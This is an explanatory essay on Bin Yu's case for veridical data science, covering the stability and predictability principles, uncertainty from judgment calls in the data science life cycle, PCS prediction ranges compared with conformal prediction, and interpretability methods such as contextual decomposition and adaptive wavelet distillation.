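# Bin Yu's public case for stability and interpretability in trustworthy AI

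## What Bin Yu argues, and the terms she uses

Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people should trust a result from data or an AI system only if it passes a check against reality, survives reasonable changes to the choices behind it, and comes from analysts who have documented those choices. She calls this approach veridical data science and bases it on the principles of predictability, computability and stability (PCS).

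Yu is Chancellor's Distinguished Professor at Berkeley in the departments of Statistics and of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. The biography in Florida State University's *Myles Hollander Distinguished Lectureship 2026* also lists posts at Bell Labs and in the deep learning group at Microsoft Research, and applied work in neuroscience, genomics and precision medicine. She is a former president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics and has been an invited speaker at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

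### The argument

Yu has made the argument in many lectures, with small changes of wording. In order, it runs like this:

1. AI rests on data science. Before there is a model, somebody has to frame a question, collect data and clean them; afterwards somebody has to interpret the output and report it. Yu calls the whole sequence the data science life cycle.
2. Every step of the life cycle contains judgment calls, meaning choices that another reasonable analyst could have made differently. A biologist who wants to know what regulates a gene can measure which molecules bind near it, or can track how its activity rises and falls with theirs.
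3. Judgment calls create uncertainty that ordinary statistics leaves out. A standard margin of error covers the luck of the sample. It does not cover the cleaning rule.
4. Hidden uncertainty leads to false discoveries, to money spent following them up, and sometimes to harm.
5. Analysts should therefore put results through reality checks and stability checks, and document their judgment calls.

Yu's argument depends mostly on the claim about missing uncertainty. *Veridical data science*, the 2020 paper in which Yu and Kumbier set out the framework in full, illustrates the claim with a model that predicts a 10% return on an investment. An investor needs to know whether similar investments returned between 8% and 12% or between −20% and 40%. Statisticians usually get such a range by assuming that some probability distribution generated the data. That distribution has a physical basis if researchers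 randomised, as in a drug trial. Otherwise it is a mental construct that needs justifying. Yu and Kumbier complain that practitioners seldom try to justify it, yet take the resulting uncertainty figures very seriously. They point to P values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) as small as one in a hundred million, which researchers rarely have enough data to calculate reliably.

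Yu's motive is the replication crisis, the discovery in the early 2010s that many published findings did not hold up when other scientists repeated the work. In *Veridical Data Science*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Waterloo, Yu (2025) cites the drug companies Amgen and Bayer, whose scientists could replicate only 11–20% of landmark findings in preclinical cancer research. Taken alone, that figure is weak evidence about judgment calls in data analysis, since a laboratory experiment can fail to repeat for reasons unrelated to statistics. In another of her examples, 73 research teams used identical survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration affects public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and because the data were the same, the differences came from how the teams analyzed them. An exercise in Yu's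 own department, on head injuries in children, also suggested that results depend on analysts' choices.

### Predictability, computability, stability

Yu uses "predictability" to mean checking an analysis against reality. Analysts usually do this by fitting a model on some of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest, though Yu and Kumbier also accept other checks, such as whether the model recovers facts that specialists already know. Choosing the test data takes judgment. Testing on a random part of the same dataset can show that a relationship holds in that sample, but an analyst who plans to use the model in another city needs to test it on data from another city.

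Computability means that people can carry out an analysis with the time and machines they have. Yu and Kumbier use the word narrowly, for the efficiency and scalability of algorithms. Their example is the search for groups of molecules that jointly regulate a gene. With a thousand candidates there are about 41 billion possible groups of four, too many to try them all. The analyst has to restrict the search, and that restriction can affect the conclusion. Computability also covers simulations, in which researchers build artificial data with known properties and check whether the method recovers them.

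Stability means that a result holds when someone replaces the choices behind it with equally defensible ones. The owner of the kitchen scale tests for it by moving the scale along the counter and weighing the sugar again. Yu and Kumbier make this precise by asking the analyst to specify a target T(D, λ), which is the result of interest computed from data D with method λ, a set of perturbations, which are alternative versions of the data and the method, and a measure of how much the target changes. The analyst drops every method whose prediction error exceeds a chosen threshold, recomputes T for the remaining combinations of data and method, and reports the spread. One such perturbation is the bootstrap, which redraws a dataset at random from itself many times and, used alone, gives a traditional confidence interval. Yu extends the same treatment to cleaning rules and rival algorithms.

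An obvious objection is that an analyst who chooses only gentle perturbations will find that everything is stable. Yu and Kumbier grant that the choice is subjective, but reply that choosing a conventional probability model is too, and that analysts usually give less justification for it. They propose PCS documentation, a notebook that combines the code with a written reason for each decision, from framing the question to interpreting the results, so that outsiders can dispute the choices. This answer is fair but incomplete, because the documentation helps only if reviewers who know the subject do the considerable work of reading and checking it.

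Yu uses "veridical" in two senses. In English the word means truthful, and she glosses the Spanish as "verified truth". She wants the conclusions to be true and the process that led to them to be truthful, in the sense of transparent. It is easier to hold an analyst to the second aim. Yu and Kumbier describe the three principles as minimum requirements, so a result that meets them may still be wrong. They also say that predictability and stability do not replace the physical experiments that prove or disprove a cause.

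### A worked case: debt and growth

In *Stability Expanded, in Reality*, Yu (2020) uses an example from economics to show the harm unexamined choices can do. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which sorted the postwar years of 20 advanced economies into four bands by the size of public debt relative to GDP. Growth averaged 4.1% a year in the lowest band, 2.8% in each of the two middle bands, and −0.1% in the highest, where debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians in Europe and the United States used the finding to argue for austerity after the financial crisis.

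Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, redid the calculation and got 2.2% for the top band. Yu's short account attributes the difference to coding errors and a few missing data points from New Zealand. Herndon and colleagues also found that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out early postwar years for Australia and Canada, and objected to how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted their averages. The New Zealand years still matter a great deal. From 1946 to 1949 the country was in the top debt band, with growth rates of 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%, an average of about 5%. The original analysis kept the United States for the same period, when its economy shrank in three years out of four.

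Herndon and colleagues refuted the claim that growth consistently drops sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP. Yu slightly overstates this when she writes that the critics invalidated the conclusion that public debt is bad for growth.

The case supports two parts of Yu's programme, access to the work and stability checks. The coding error was a plain mistake that came to light through access to the work. The critics could not reproduce the published figures from the public data alone, and succeeded only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Which years to drop and how to weight countries were choices, and a stability check that restored the missing years would have changed the headline number. Reinhart and Rogoff had stressed that their findings were robust across countries and periods, but readers could not tell which alternatives they had tried.

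### Two cultures or one

In a 2001 paper, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman divided statistics, Yu's discipline, into two cultures. Statisticians in the first assume a probability model of how nature produced the data and estimate the model's parameters. Those in the second, which is closer to machine learning, treat nature's mechanism as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. Yu dates her move into machine learning to that paper and to her conversations with Breiman.

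Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, returned to the subject nearly two decades later and still saw a "radical difference" between traditional regression and pure prediction. He thought the work of reuniting them had barely begun, mainly because theory was lacking. Yu and Barter (2020), in *The Data Science Process*, replied that practitioners had largely done it already. They pointed out that people rarely derive a regression equation from verified domain knowledge. If people defend the equation at all, they tend to do so by showing that it predicts well, which is supposed to be the standard for pure prediction. Efron had also said that prediction algorithms neglect attribution, which means finding out which variables matter. Yu and Barter offered iterative random forests as a counterexample. This method, from Yu's group, builds on a standard prediction algorithm and has identified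 interactions between genes in fruit-fly embryos.

PCS is meant to be the single culture. Prediction belongs to both traditions, computability comes from machine learning, and stability comes from statistics, where it extends Efron's bootstrap. PCS is persuasive as a description of what analysts do, but less persuasive as an answer to Efron's complaint about theory, because Yu and Barter do not supply the theory. They hold that theory matters less than empirical evidence and can follow from it, and Yu and Kumbier list the theoretical links among the three principles as work still to do.

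Although Yu's programme is named after truth, Yu and Barter write that no underlying truth "is ever really attainable" by a model of either kind, and that they now aim for accurate approximation, in a particular domain and by a particular measure. In Yu's usage, then, "true" means roughly close enough for a particular purpose, by a disclosed measure, so readers need to know the purpose to judge whether a model is true.

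### Real problems as the measure of methods

*Stability Expanded, in Reality* is mostly about that knowledge. Yu wrote it in response to two lists of ten research challenges for data science, one by the statisticians Xuming He and Xihong Lin and one by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. Both lists consisted largely of technical topics such as privacy, fairness and causal inference. Yu answered that the ten most exciting challenges would be pressing real-world problems, and she suggested some, including controlling Covid-19 without wrecking the economy and designing genomic therapies for Alzheimer's disease. She argued that methods and theories should serve such problems and be judged by how much they help.

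Wing had listed automating data preparation as a challenge. Yu accepted that some automation is necessary but wanted people to stay in the loop, to monitor the process and decide the ambiguous cases that a machine flags. People are needed for these judgment calls because whether an odd value is an error or a discovery often depends on facts outside the dataset.

Yu also makes a demand of her colleagues. She wrote that statistics and machine learning produce "way too many new algorithms" for the number of new data problems they solve, and called this a waste of people and computers. She wants anyone who proposes an algorithm to make a serious attempt at solving at least one new problem with it, and she wants universities to reward quality and impact over the number of papers. Applied strictly, the rule about algorithms would disadvantage mathematicians whose results find a use decades later.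 Yu herself applies it less strictly. Her 2013 paper on stability includes a theorem about regression with very many variables, which grew out of a brain-imaging project but was hardly a tool for finishing it.

### How the case grew

*Stability* (Yu, 2013) began as the Tukey Lecture that Yu gave in Istanbul in July 2012. In the paper, she argued that a reproducible finding must, at a minimum, be stable under reasonable perturbations of the data and the model. Part of her evidence was a survey of 788 retracted papers, 69% of which had "error" recorded as the cause. Yu inferred that statistical analysis was probably involved, but the records do not establish this.

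The brain-imaging project gave her firmer ground. Her group was predicting activity in small cubes of the visual cortex from features of the films that volunteers were watching. The usual procedure picked whichever set of features predicted best, but the set could change when the researchers removed a little of the data. Yu and a colleague therefore refitted the model on subsets, measured how far its fitted values scattered, and favoured versions with little scatter. The average model shrank from 58.8 features to 24.3, while the correlation between predicted and observed activity slipped only from 0.506 to 0.499. Models of very different size had predicted almost equally well, so prediction alone could not tell the researchers which features to believe in. (Whether the surviving 24 are the ones the brain uses is a separate matter.)

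At that point stability covered data and models. In January 2019 Yu and Kumbier posted a first version of their paper, titled "Three principles of data science". Later that year Yu gave the Breiman Lecture at NeurIPS, and its title, *Veridical Data Science* (Yu, 2019), introduced the new name to a machine-learning audience. The finished paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2020. It extended stability to the whole life cycle, including the wording of the question and the cleaning of the data, and added documentation and procedures for turning perturbations into ranges and tests.

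Yu began using "AI" in her titles in 2023. In *Veridical Data Science Toward Trustworthy AI*, for a lecture in San Diego that October, Yu (2023) used Bill Gates's comparison of AI with nuclear energy as her epigraph and wrote that judgment calls are often responsible for the "dangers" of AI. This is a much larger claim than anything in the 2013 paper, and the examples she announced with it, a heart disease, a clinical decision rule and the early detection of cancer, bear on only part of it. They show how hidden choices can distort a medical prediction. Deliberate misuse of a capable model is also a danger of AI, but it does not result from choices about how to clean data.

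In May 2024, the *Harvard Data Science Review* published Yu's essay *After Computational Reproducibility: Scientific Reproducibility and Trustworthy AI*. According to *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), it was one of 16 discussions of an article by the statistician David Donoho. Yu and her former student Rebecca Barter published a textbook that October. In *Veridical Data Science*, a message on the University of Waterloo's website, Yu says the book took nine years, during which the framework kept changing. By the Waterloo lecture in September 2025, she was calling PCS a practical prerequisite for interpretable machine learning and for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

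In her 2026 lectures, Yu turned towards the people who rely on AI. Announcing a February online talk in *Veridical Data Science towards Trustworthy AI*, Yu (2026) described teaching AI to communicate how confident users should be in its predictions, and promised a method for computing prediction ranges. The programme for her May lecture at Oregon State University, which Henry (2026) described in *Milne Lecture 2026*, added Green Shielding, a proposal to study how ordinary differences in users' wording change a model's answers. Yu's abstract for her lecture at Florida State University on 6 November 2026 is nearly the same as the Oregon one. It attributes "many of the risks associated with AI" to uncertainty from judgment calls and again ends with Green Shielding, which extends the idea of a perturbation from the analyst's choices to a user's phrasing of a question.

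## Whether a good test score is enough to trust a model

Most people who build predictive models score each candidate on held-out data, which they did not use for fitting, and keep the winner. Anyone with the same files and scoring rule gets the same number, whatever they think of the model or its builder. A test costs very little compared with an experiment, and a single number lets people rank a two-line equation against a neural network. Yu disputes none of this. Her framework starts with the same test, and *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, grants that picking the best scorer is theoretically sound if the data are unlimited.

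Yu objects to stopping at the test score. The score depends on many choices the analyst makes before the test, and models with the same score can give different answers about the same person. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 100 patients out of 1,000. If they err on different patients, they disagree about 200 people, and a doctor can't use the score to choose between them. Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

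### Choices before the test

Choices made in preparing the data can change which algorithm predicts best. Yu and Barter's textbook gives an example in chapter 13, *Producing the Final Prediction Results*, which returns to a set of house sales in Ames, Iowa. A random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, had predicted the prices best, but that comparison used only one cleaned version of the data. Yu and Barter listed seven choices they had made along the way, such as how many neighbourhoods to keep as separate categories and whether to predict the price or its square root. The alternatives gave them 336 versions of the data. They trained every algorithm on every version, and none of the ten best of the resulting 2,016 models was a random forest.

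The winner was a type of linear regression that predicted the square root of the price, with a typical error of $16,738. On fresh test data, its error rose to $18,164. That increase is about twice the gap between first and tenth place, so the order within the top ten means little.

Sometimes the choices hardly matter. The same chapter covers an online shop that wants to predict which visitors will buy something. Yu and Barter cleaned the data in 16 ways, and random forests took all the top ten places with almost identical scores. An analyst who had tried only one version would probably have chosen the same algorithm, but would not have known how safe the choice was.

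The house-price example counts more against small comparisons than against test scores, because Yu and Barter found their better model by running a larger comparison and looking at the scores. The head-injury study is harder for a defender of test scores to answer, because there the model stayed the same and its score changed.

### One decision rule, nineteen scores

*PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) uses records on more than 43,000 children with head injuries, which the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) collected in 25 emergency departments. PECARN's doctors wanted to identify children with almost no risk of a clinically important brain injury (one that needs an intervention such as surgery), so that hospitals could spare them a CT scan. Rewolinski and Yu cite an estimate that one in every 313 head scans of children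 leads to a cancer, and only about 5% of scans find an injury.

The emergency department records are messy. Staff left some fields blank by mistake and filled others with the code 92, for "not applicable". For some children, the total Glasgow Coma Score, a standard measure of consciousness, does not match the sum of its three parts. In spring 2025 Yu asked the 57 students on a graduate course at Berkeley to clean the data. They all had the same documentation and the same advice from a paediatric emergency doctor, and 19 of them let Rewolinski and Yu use the results. Some had kept fewer than a fifth of the variables, and others had removed nearly a third of the children from the data.

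Rewolinski and Yu then applied a fixed decision rule from PECARN's published work to all 19 versions. The rule recommends a scan for a child with signs of altered mental status or of a skull fracture, and every student had kept the variables it needs. The false negative rate, which measures how often the rule misses an injury, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38% across versions. To compare this with ordinary sampling error, Rewolinski and Yu drew 100 bootstrap samples from each version and applied the rule again. The rates varied more between students' versions than between bootstrap samples of any one version, although they note that a few extreme values contributed to this.

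They also tried a model that could change with the data, a logistic regression, which is a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it to 70% of each version and tested it on the rest. Four versions still had gaps, so Rewolinski and Yu had to clean them further. The model recommended a scan if the estimated risk of a serious injury was above 1 in 313, the risk of cancer from the scan itself. This time they compared the spread of the middle half of the rates, which was wider across students than across bootstrap samples for 14 of the 19 datasets. For the other five, chance variation in the sample mattered at least as much as the cleaning.

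So the two kinds of uncertainty were roughly the same size. If they are equal and independent, a margin of error that covers only sampling must be about 1.4 times as wide to cover both. That difference is worth knowing, but it does little to discredit the original figure.

These false negative rates look too small to have been calculated in the usual way, as missed cases divided by all injured children. A rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000, which requires at least 2,000 seriously injured children. Even if all 43,000 children had been scanned and 5% of the scans had found something, there would be only about 2,150 injuries of any severity. Rewolinski and Yu do not state their denominator, but they probably divided by all the children or by all those whom the rule would not scan. If they divided by all the children, the rates correspond to between about 20 and 160 missed injuries in a full set of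 43,000. An earlier run of the exercise, in 2021, also suggests that the usual measure would give larger numbers. Yu's Waterloo slides list the uncertainty from cleaning in that run as 10% of sensitivity, the share of injured children that a model catches. The comparison between cleaning and sampling does not depend on the denominator, as long as Rewolinski and Yu used the same one for both.

A second difficulty is that Rewolinski and Yu appear to have scored the rule on whichever children each student had kept. In their own chapter, Yu and Barter warn that scores on different sets of cases are not comparable, and tell analysts who drop cases to compare models only on the cases that every version shares. Some of the spread therefore comes from testing on different children, and the study is a poor measure of how uncertain the prediction for any one child is. It is still good evidence that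 a published score depends on who cleaned the test data, which would matter to a hospital choosing between two published rules.

The analysts were also student volunteers from a single class. Yu asks for reasonable perturbations, and an experienced analyst might not think it reasonable to discard a third of the patients. But the 73 teams who studied immigration and social policy were professionals, and they disagreed about the direction of an effect. Rewolinski and Yu also cite a study by Elliot Gould and colleagues in ecology and evolutionary biology, where qualified analysts drew different conclusions from the same data. Inexperience therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement. However, the teams in these studies were estimating effects and had no held-out answers to check themselves against, so someone who trusts test scores could reply that they needed a test.

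### Ranges instead of single answers

Yu's remedy is to keep several good models and report how far their predictions spread. The procedure for PCS prediction ranges has four steps:

1. Screen the models. The analyst prepares the data in one or more defensible ways, fits several kinds of model, and discards those that predict badly on validation data.
2. Bootstrap. The analyst refits each surviving model on, say, 100 random redraws of the training data.
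3. Form the ranges. For each new case, the analyst takes the middle 90% of the predictions from all these refitted models.
4. Scale them. The analyst checks how often such ranges contain the truth in cases with known outcomes, and multiplies their widths by whatever factor brings that share to the target.

In an invented example, an analyst keeps three models and fits each to 100 bootstrap samples, so every house gets 300 predictions. For an ordinary terraced house, the median prediction is $300,000 and the middle 90% runs from $290,000 to $320,000. For a converted chapel, the median is the same, but the models' predictions differ more and the range is $250,000 to $350,000. Among houses that have already sold, only 70% of such ranges contain the sale price. Doubling the distance from the median to each end of the range raises that share to 90%, so the analyst reports $280,000 to $340,000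 for the terraced house and $200,000 to $400,000 for the chapel.

The main alternative is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, split conformal, the analyst fits one model, measures its errors on held-out cases, and uses them to set the same margin for every new prediction. If 90% of the errors were below $45,000, both houses would get a range of $255,000 to $345,000, which is probably too wide for the terraced house and too narrow for the chapel. Better versions exist, such as studentized conformal prediction, which widens the margin for cases that are harder to predict.

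Yu reports that on 17 regression datasets both approaches reached the desired coverage, and that PCS ranges were about 20% narrower than those of the best conformal method. A narrower range is more useful when coverage is equal. The gain was similar on six classification datasets, and PCS did better on five of them. Yu's message on the Waterloo website gives the same 20% for 23 datasets, presumably the two groups together. But these results come from the group that invented the method, and they do not test its most distinctive claim, because the researchers used only one cleaned version of each dataset. The slides label the datasets "no data cleaning uncertainty". Yu attributes the better performance to the screening and the bootstrap.

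For images, the equivalent of a range is a list of labels that should include the right one, and a shorter list is better. A full bootstrap is very slow because it retrains a neural network many times. Yu's group instead tried perturbing a trained network, either by randomly switching off some of its units (dropout) or by adding random noise to its weights. The table gives the average number of labels and the computing time on three collections of photographs, with 100, 200 and 365 categories.

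| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conformal method | 6.5 labels, 2 min | 10.6 labels, 3 min | 11.2 labels, 3 min |
| PCS, full bootstrap | 3.7 labels, 350 min | 8.3 labels, 2,000 min | 8.8 labels, 2,500 min |
| PCS, dropout | 4.4 labels, 4 min | 9.8 labels, 5 min | 9.8 labels, 4 min |
| PCS, added noise | 4.2 labels, 3 min | 9.4 labels, 5 min | 9.6 labels, 3 min |

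The shortcuts keep most of the gain and take roughly as much computing as conformal prediction. That largely answers the complaint that PCS needs too much computing, at least for a network as small as the one in these tests. Labour remains a problem, because somebody has to write and check every alternative way of cleaning the data. Rewolinski and Yu suggest that language models can draft the code, provided the analyst verifies it.

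### What the ranges guarantee

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee that its ranges will cover the truth as often as promised on average, even if the model is bad. The guarantee depends mainly on exchangeability, which means roughly that shuffling the new cases in among the old ones wouldn't change the statistics. Users of PCS ranges assume that the validation set is a good proxy for future data. In practice the two assumptions tend to fail together. For example, if house prices crash, ranges based on last year's sales will be wrong whichever method produced them.

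Yu's group has also shown mathematically that the scaling step in PCS is a new form of conformal prediction, and that a modified version of the whole procedure has valid coverage under exchangeability. The test results favour the unmodified procedure, but it lacks that guarantee.

Even a valid coverage guarantee holds only on average. Azizi and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of case unless its ranges are infinitely wide. Coverage could be 90% overall but 97% for one group of patients and 60% for another. Yu reports that PCS and studentized conformal prediction adjusted the widths of their ranges to reach the target within natural subgroups of the data, such as richer and poorer areas of Miami, but split conformal prediction did not.

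Azizi and colleagues also found a weakness in PCS ranges. Two identical houses can sell for different sums, so every model may agree on a price and still be wrong about the sale. PCS measures disagreement among models and has no separate term for this noise, and the scaling step has to stretch the disagreement to cover both. Their method, CLEAR, uses

range = prediction ± (γ₁ × noise + γ₂ × disagreement)

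and chooses the two multipliers on held-out data. Across the same 17 datasets, the new ranges were on average 17.5% narrower than calibrated PCS ranges and 28.3% narrower than those from a method that models only the noise. Stability, then, is one ingredient of uncertainty. A result that barely moves under perturbation can still be a poor guide to a single case.

### Who decides what is reasonable

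Yu describes the framework in her slides as "necessarily vague", so that analysts can use what they know about their field. She has a point, since the students could not have learned from any general rule that 92 means "not applicable" on a PECARN form. But vagueness makes results harder to compare, and easy comparison was one of the main attractions of the test score. Two careful teams with different lists of perturbations will report different ranges for the same house, and a buyer cannot tell whether the wider range reflects a worse model or a more thorough team. Rewolinski and Yu recommend choosing the measure of stability in advance, as analysts already do with accuracy. This helps, but it does not settle which perturbations to include.

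Otherwise Yu relies on documentation. Her group publishes a template for it and has posted the completed record of its heart-disease project online. Publishing such a record is still unusual. Rewolinski and Yu praise PECARN for releasing its data, its forms and a guide to them. But the network published no code for cleaning or modelling, so outsiders cannot easily evaluate the choices it made at those stages.

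Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, has reached a similar view. In 2014, he and Eric Loken wrote about "forking paths", the many analyses that a researcher might have run on the same data, and Yu's slides cite this as related work. In his 2024 blog post *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, Gelman writes that a "trail of breadcrumbs" helps readers understand and trust an analysis. He also treats working assumptions, for example that 200 participants will be enough, as hypotheses, and Yu would call them judgment calls.

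Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, use Yu's term "veridical data science" for the general problem of combining data, domain knowledge, modelling and computation, and they call fitting these steps into a general theory an "ongoing challenge". They acknowledge PCS more than they evaluate it, but their own Bayesian workflow has much in common with it. They fit many models, do not assume that they have listed every possible one, and prefer averaging predictions to choosing a single model. They differ from Yu in wanting to know why results change between analyses. If the benefit of a treatment looks larger after an adjustment for age, a range that merges the two analyses would hide the difference they want to explain. They also doubt that the various workflows can easily be unified, which is in tension with Yu's hope for a single culture.

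Yu's textbook has been warmly received, but praise for its teaching is not evidence that PCS ranges work. Yuval and Yoav Benjamini reviewed it for the *Harvard Data Science Review*. According to the editor's note, which Yu quotes on her slides, they concluded that it suits students of all levels. Yuval Benjamini is not a complete outsider, since Yu and Barter thank him in *Acknowledgements* as a former teaching assistant on the course that the book grew out of.

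Some fields prefer pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Rewolinski and Yu object that this can keep researchers from noticing what they did not expect. They offer PCS as a compromise, in which researchers explore freely but demand strong evidence before drawing a conclusion. Pre-registration stops an analyst from picking the most favorable analysis afterwards, but it doesn't show what other analyses would have found. All 73 immigration teams could have registered their plans and still disagreed. PCS does compare alternative analyses, but an analyst who chooses the perturbations after seeing the results can leave out those that weaken the conclusion. Researchers could register the list of perturbations in advance, which seems better for a confirmatory study than either remedy alone.

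None of these measures helps if every analysis shares the same mistake. Rewolinski and Yu compare PCS to combining "the opinions of good doctors" when one is seriously ill. That is sensible advice, but doctors who all read the same mislabelled scan will agree. If PECARN's staff had recorded mental status badly, all 19 students would have worked with the same errors, and any test set drawn from those records would have contained them too. The model could then pass both the test and the stability check and still be wrong. Yu's answer is that the reality check has to come from new data or a physical experiment. Her collaborators, for example, silenced genes in the laboratory to test their heart-disease findings.

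## Whether trust requires interpretability

A model can pass a test on held-out data and a stability check even if people cannot follow how it reaches its answers. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks doctors need proof that a model works more than they need an explanation of how it works. Yu's group has invented several ways of interpreting networks, but she thinks whether trust requires interpretability depends on who will use the model and for what.

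### What counts as an interpretation

Yu's definition of interpretability comes from *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), which she co-wrote with Murdoch, Singh and colleagues. The paper defines interpreting a model as using it to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. For example, a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different knowledge from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

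Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the real relationships, since conclusions drawn from a badly fitting model are suspect. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the result helps the intended audience. The first two often conflict. A short decision tree is easy to describe correctly but may predict poorly, while a large neural network may predict well but be hard to describe correctly. They use relevancy to decide the trade-off, so an auditor looking for unfairness might accept some loss of predictive accuracy.

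Yu wants an interpretation to pass the same checks as any other result of data analysis. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes under reasonable perturbations. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness*, her lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Yu (2022) named two sources of trust in an interpretation: confirmation from scientists in an established field, and a quality-controlled data science life cycle. Confirmation from scientists catches nonsense, but it also favours interpretations that match what they already believe. There may be no established fact to check a real discovery against, in which case someone has to run an experiment.

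### Contextual decomposition

Many explanations of a network's output give each word in a sentence its own score. Yu's example of the problem is "The movie was not good". A reader knows that "good" is positive, "not" is roughly neutral, and "not good" is negative, but separate scores for "not" and "good" cannot represent all three.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition, which scores phrases as well as words. They designed it for LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each. It works like this:

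1. Choose a phrase, such as "good". Split every internal number into β, the part due to the phrase alone, and γ, the part that involves anything else.
2. Follow both parts through the network's multiplications. If the network multiplies (a + b) by (c + d), where a and c come from the phrase, then ac goes into β. The other three products involve the surrounding words, so they go into γ.
3. Divide up the curved functions. An LSTM passes sums through functions such as tanh, which do not simply add: tanh(1) is 0.76, but tanh(2) is only 0.96. The method gives each input its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add them. Two inputs of 1 would get 0.48 each.
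4. After the last word, apply the network's final weights to β. The result is the phrase's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" scores +2, "not" scores −0.5 and "not good" scores −3. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the phrase's score leaves −4.5, which measures what the network has learned about the combination.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu tested contextual decomposition on film and restaurant reviews. In "used to be my favorite", the older methods they tried rated "favorite" as negative or neutral, because the sentiment of the whole phrase affected the word's score. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. They then looked for film reviews with a long passage that contradicted the overall verdict, and measured how well each method separated the positive passages from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to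 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, and the best of the other methods scored 0.61. Integrated gradients, a well-known alternative, labelled 87% of the positive passages as negative.

These tests measure descriptive accuracy only indirectly, because they score explanations against people's judgments of the phrases. If the network got a phrase wrong, a faithful explanation would score worse for showing the error. The network classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly, so this probably did not happen often. The method also involves judgment calls. For instance, its inventors left one of the network's gates undivided because dividing it did not improve the results.

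### Replacing the network with something smaller

Yu's group later applied contextual decomposition to a network that estimates properties of the universe from maps of its mass. Cosmologists learn little from knowing which pixels matter, because they think in terms of structures of different sizes. In a later version of the lecture at the IHES, a mathematics institute near Paris, Yu (2023) said this problem led to adaptive wavelet distillation.

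A wavelet is a short wave-shaped pattern. By stretching it and sliding it along, an analyst can describe any signal as a sum of copies at different scales and positions, each with its own coefficient. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, start with a trained network and a standard wavelet. They compute how much the network's output would change if each coefficient changed slightly, and call this the coefficient's attribution. Then they adjust the wavelet's shape to minimise

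loss = reconstruction error + wavelet penalty + γ × total size of the attributions

The reconstruction error ensures that the coefficients still contain all the information in the signal. The wavelet penalty keeps the wavelet's shape mathematically valid and favours descriptions with few large coefficients. The last term, whose weight γ the analyst chooses, favours a shape for which the network relies on only a few coefficients. Ha and colleagues then use a much simpler model, instead of the network, to make predictions from the new wavelet.

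They tried this on two problems. In the first, they used 100,000 simulated maps to estimate the density of matter in the universe. In the second, they used the brightness of one protein, clathrin, to predict whether a cell would succeed in pulling in a package from its surface. The table combines their results with figures from Yu's 2022 slides.

| Model | Matter density: typical error | Cell biology: variation explained |
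|---|---|---|
| Adaptive wavelet distillation | 0.0103 | 26.3% |
| Original neural network | 0.0116 | 23.7% |
| Adapted wavelet, no attributions | 0.0135 | 23.1% |
| Standard wavelet | 0.0157 | 19.7% |

The small models beat the networks on both problems. In cosmology, four filters with about a thousand coefficients replaced about ten million parameters. The filters picked out bright peaks in the maps, where physicists expect much of the information to be. The cell model was a linear equation with 30 coefficients. Its wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists know about how the protein coat forms and disassembles. Yu reports that five random starting points gave virtually the same wavelet.

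The third row of the table is the most informative because it shows how the wavelet performs when it adapts to the data without the network. It performs worse than the network on both problems, so the wavelet needed something from the network. However, the cell model still leaves almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and Ha and colleagues developed the method on the cosmology problem, so only the cell data test it on a new problem. Different penalty settings also produced very different wavelets. The researchers chose among them by predictive performance, and the agreement between random starts does not test that choice.

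### Genes that thicken the heart

The cosmology project used the readable model to make predictions, but in Yu's best-known biomedical project, on hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the team wanted only the interpretation. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a disease, often inherited, in which the heart muscle thickens. Geneticists usually look for variants one at a time, but variants can also have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is called epistasis.

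In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) took heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank and used a neural network to measure each person's left ventricular mass. They used two standard genetic screens to narrow 15 million variants to 1,405. They then trained a form of iterative random forest to distinguish people with high ventricular mass from people with low mass, and looked for variants that often appeared on the same path through its decision trees. Since any cut-off between high and low is arbitrary, they used three and kept only the findings that were stable across all of them. Three interactions remained, all involving the little-studied gene CCDC141.

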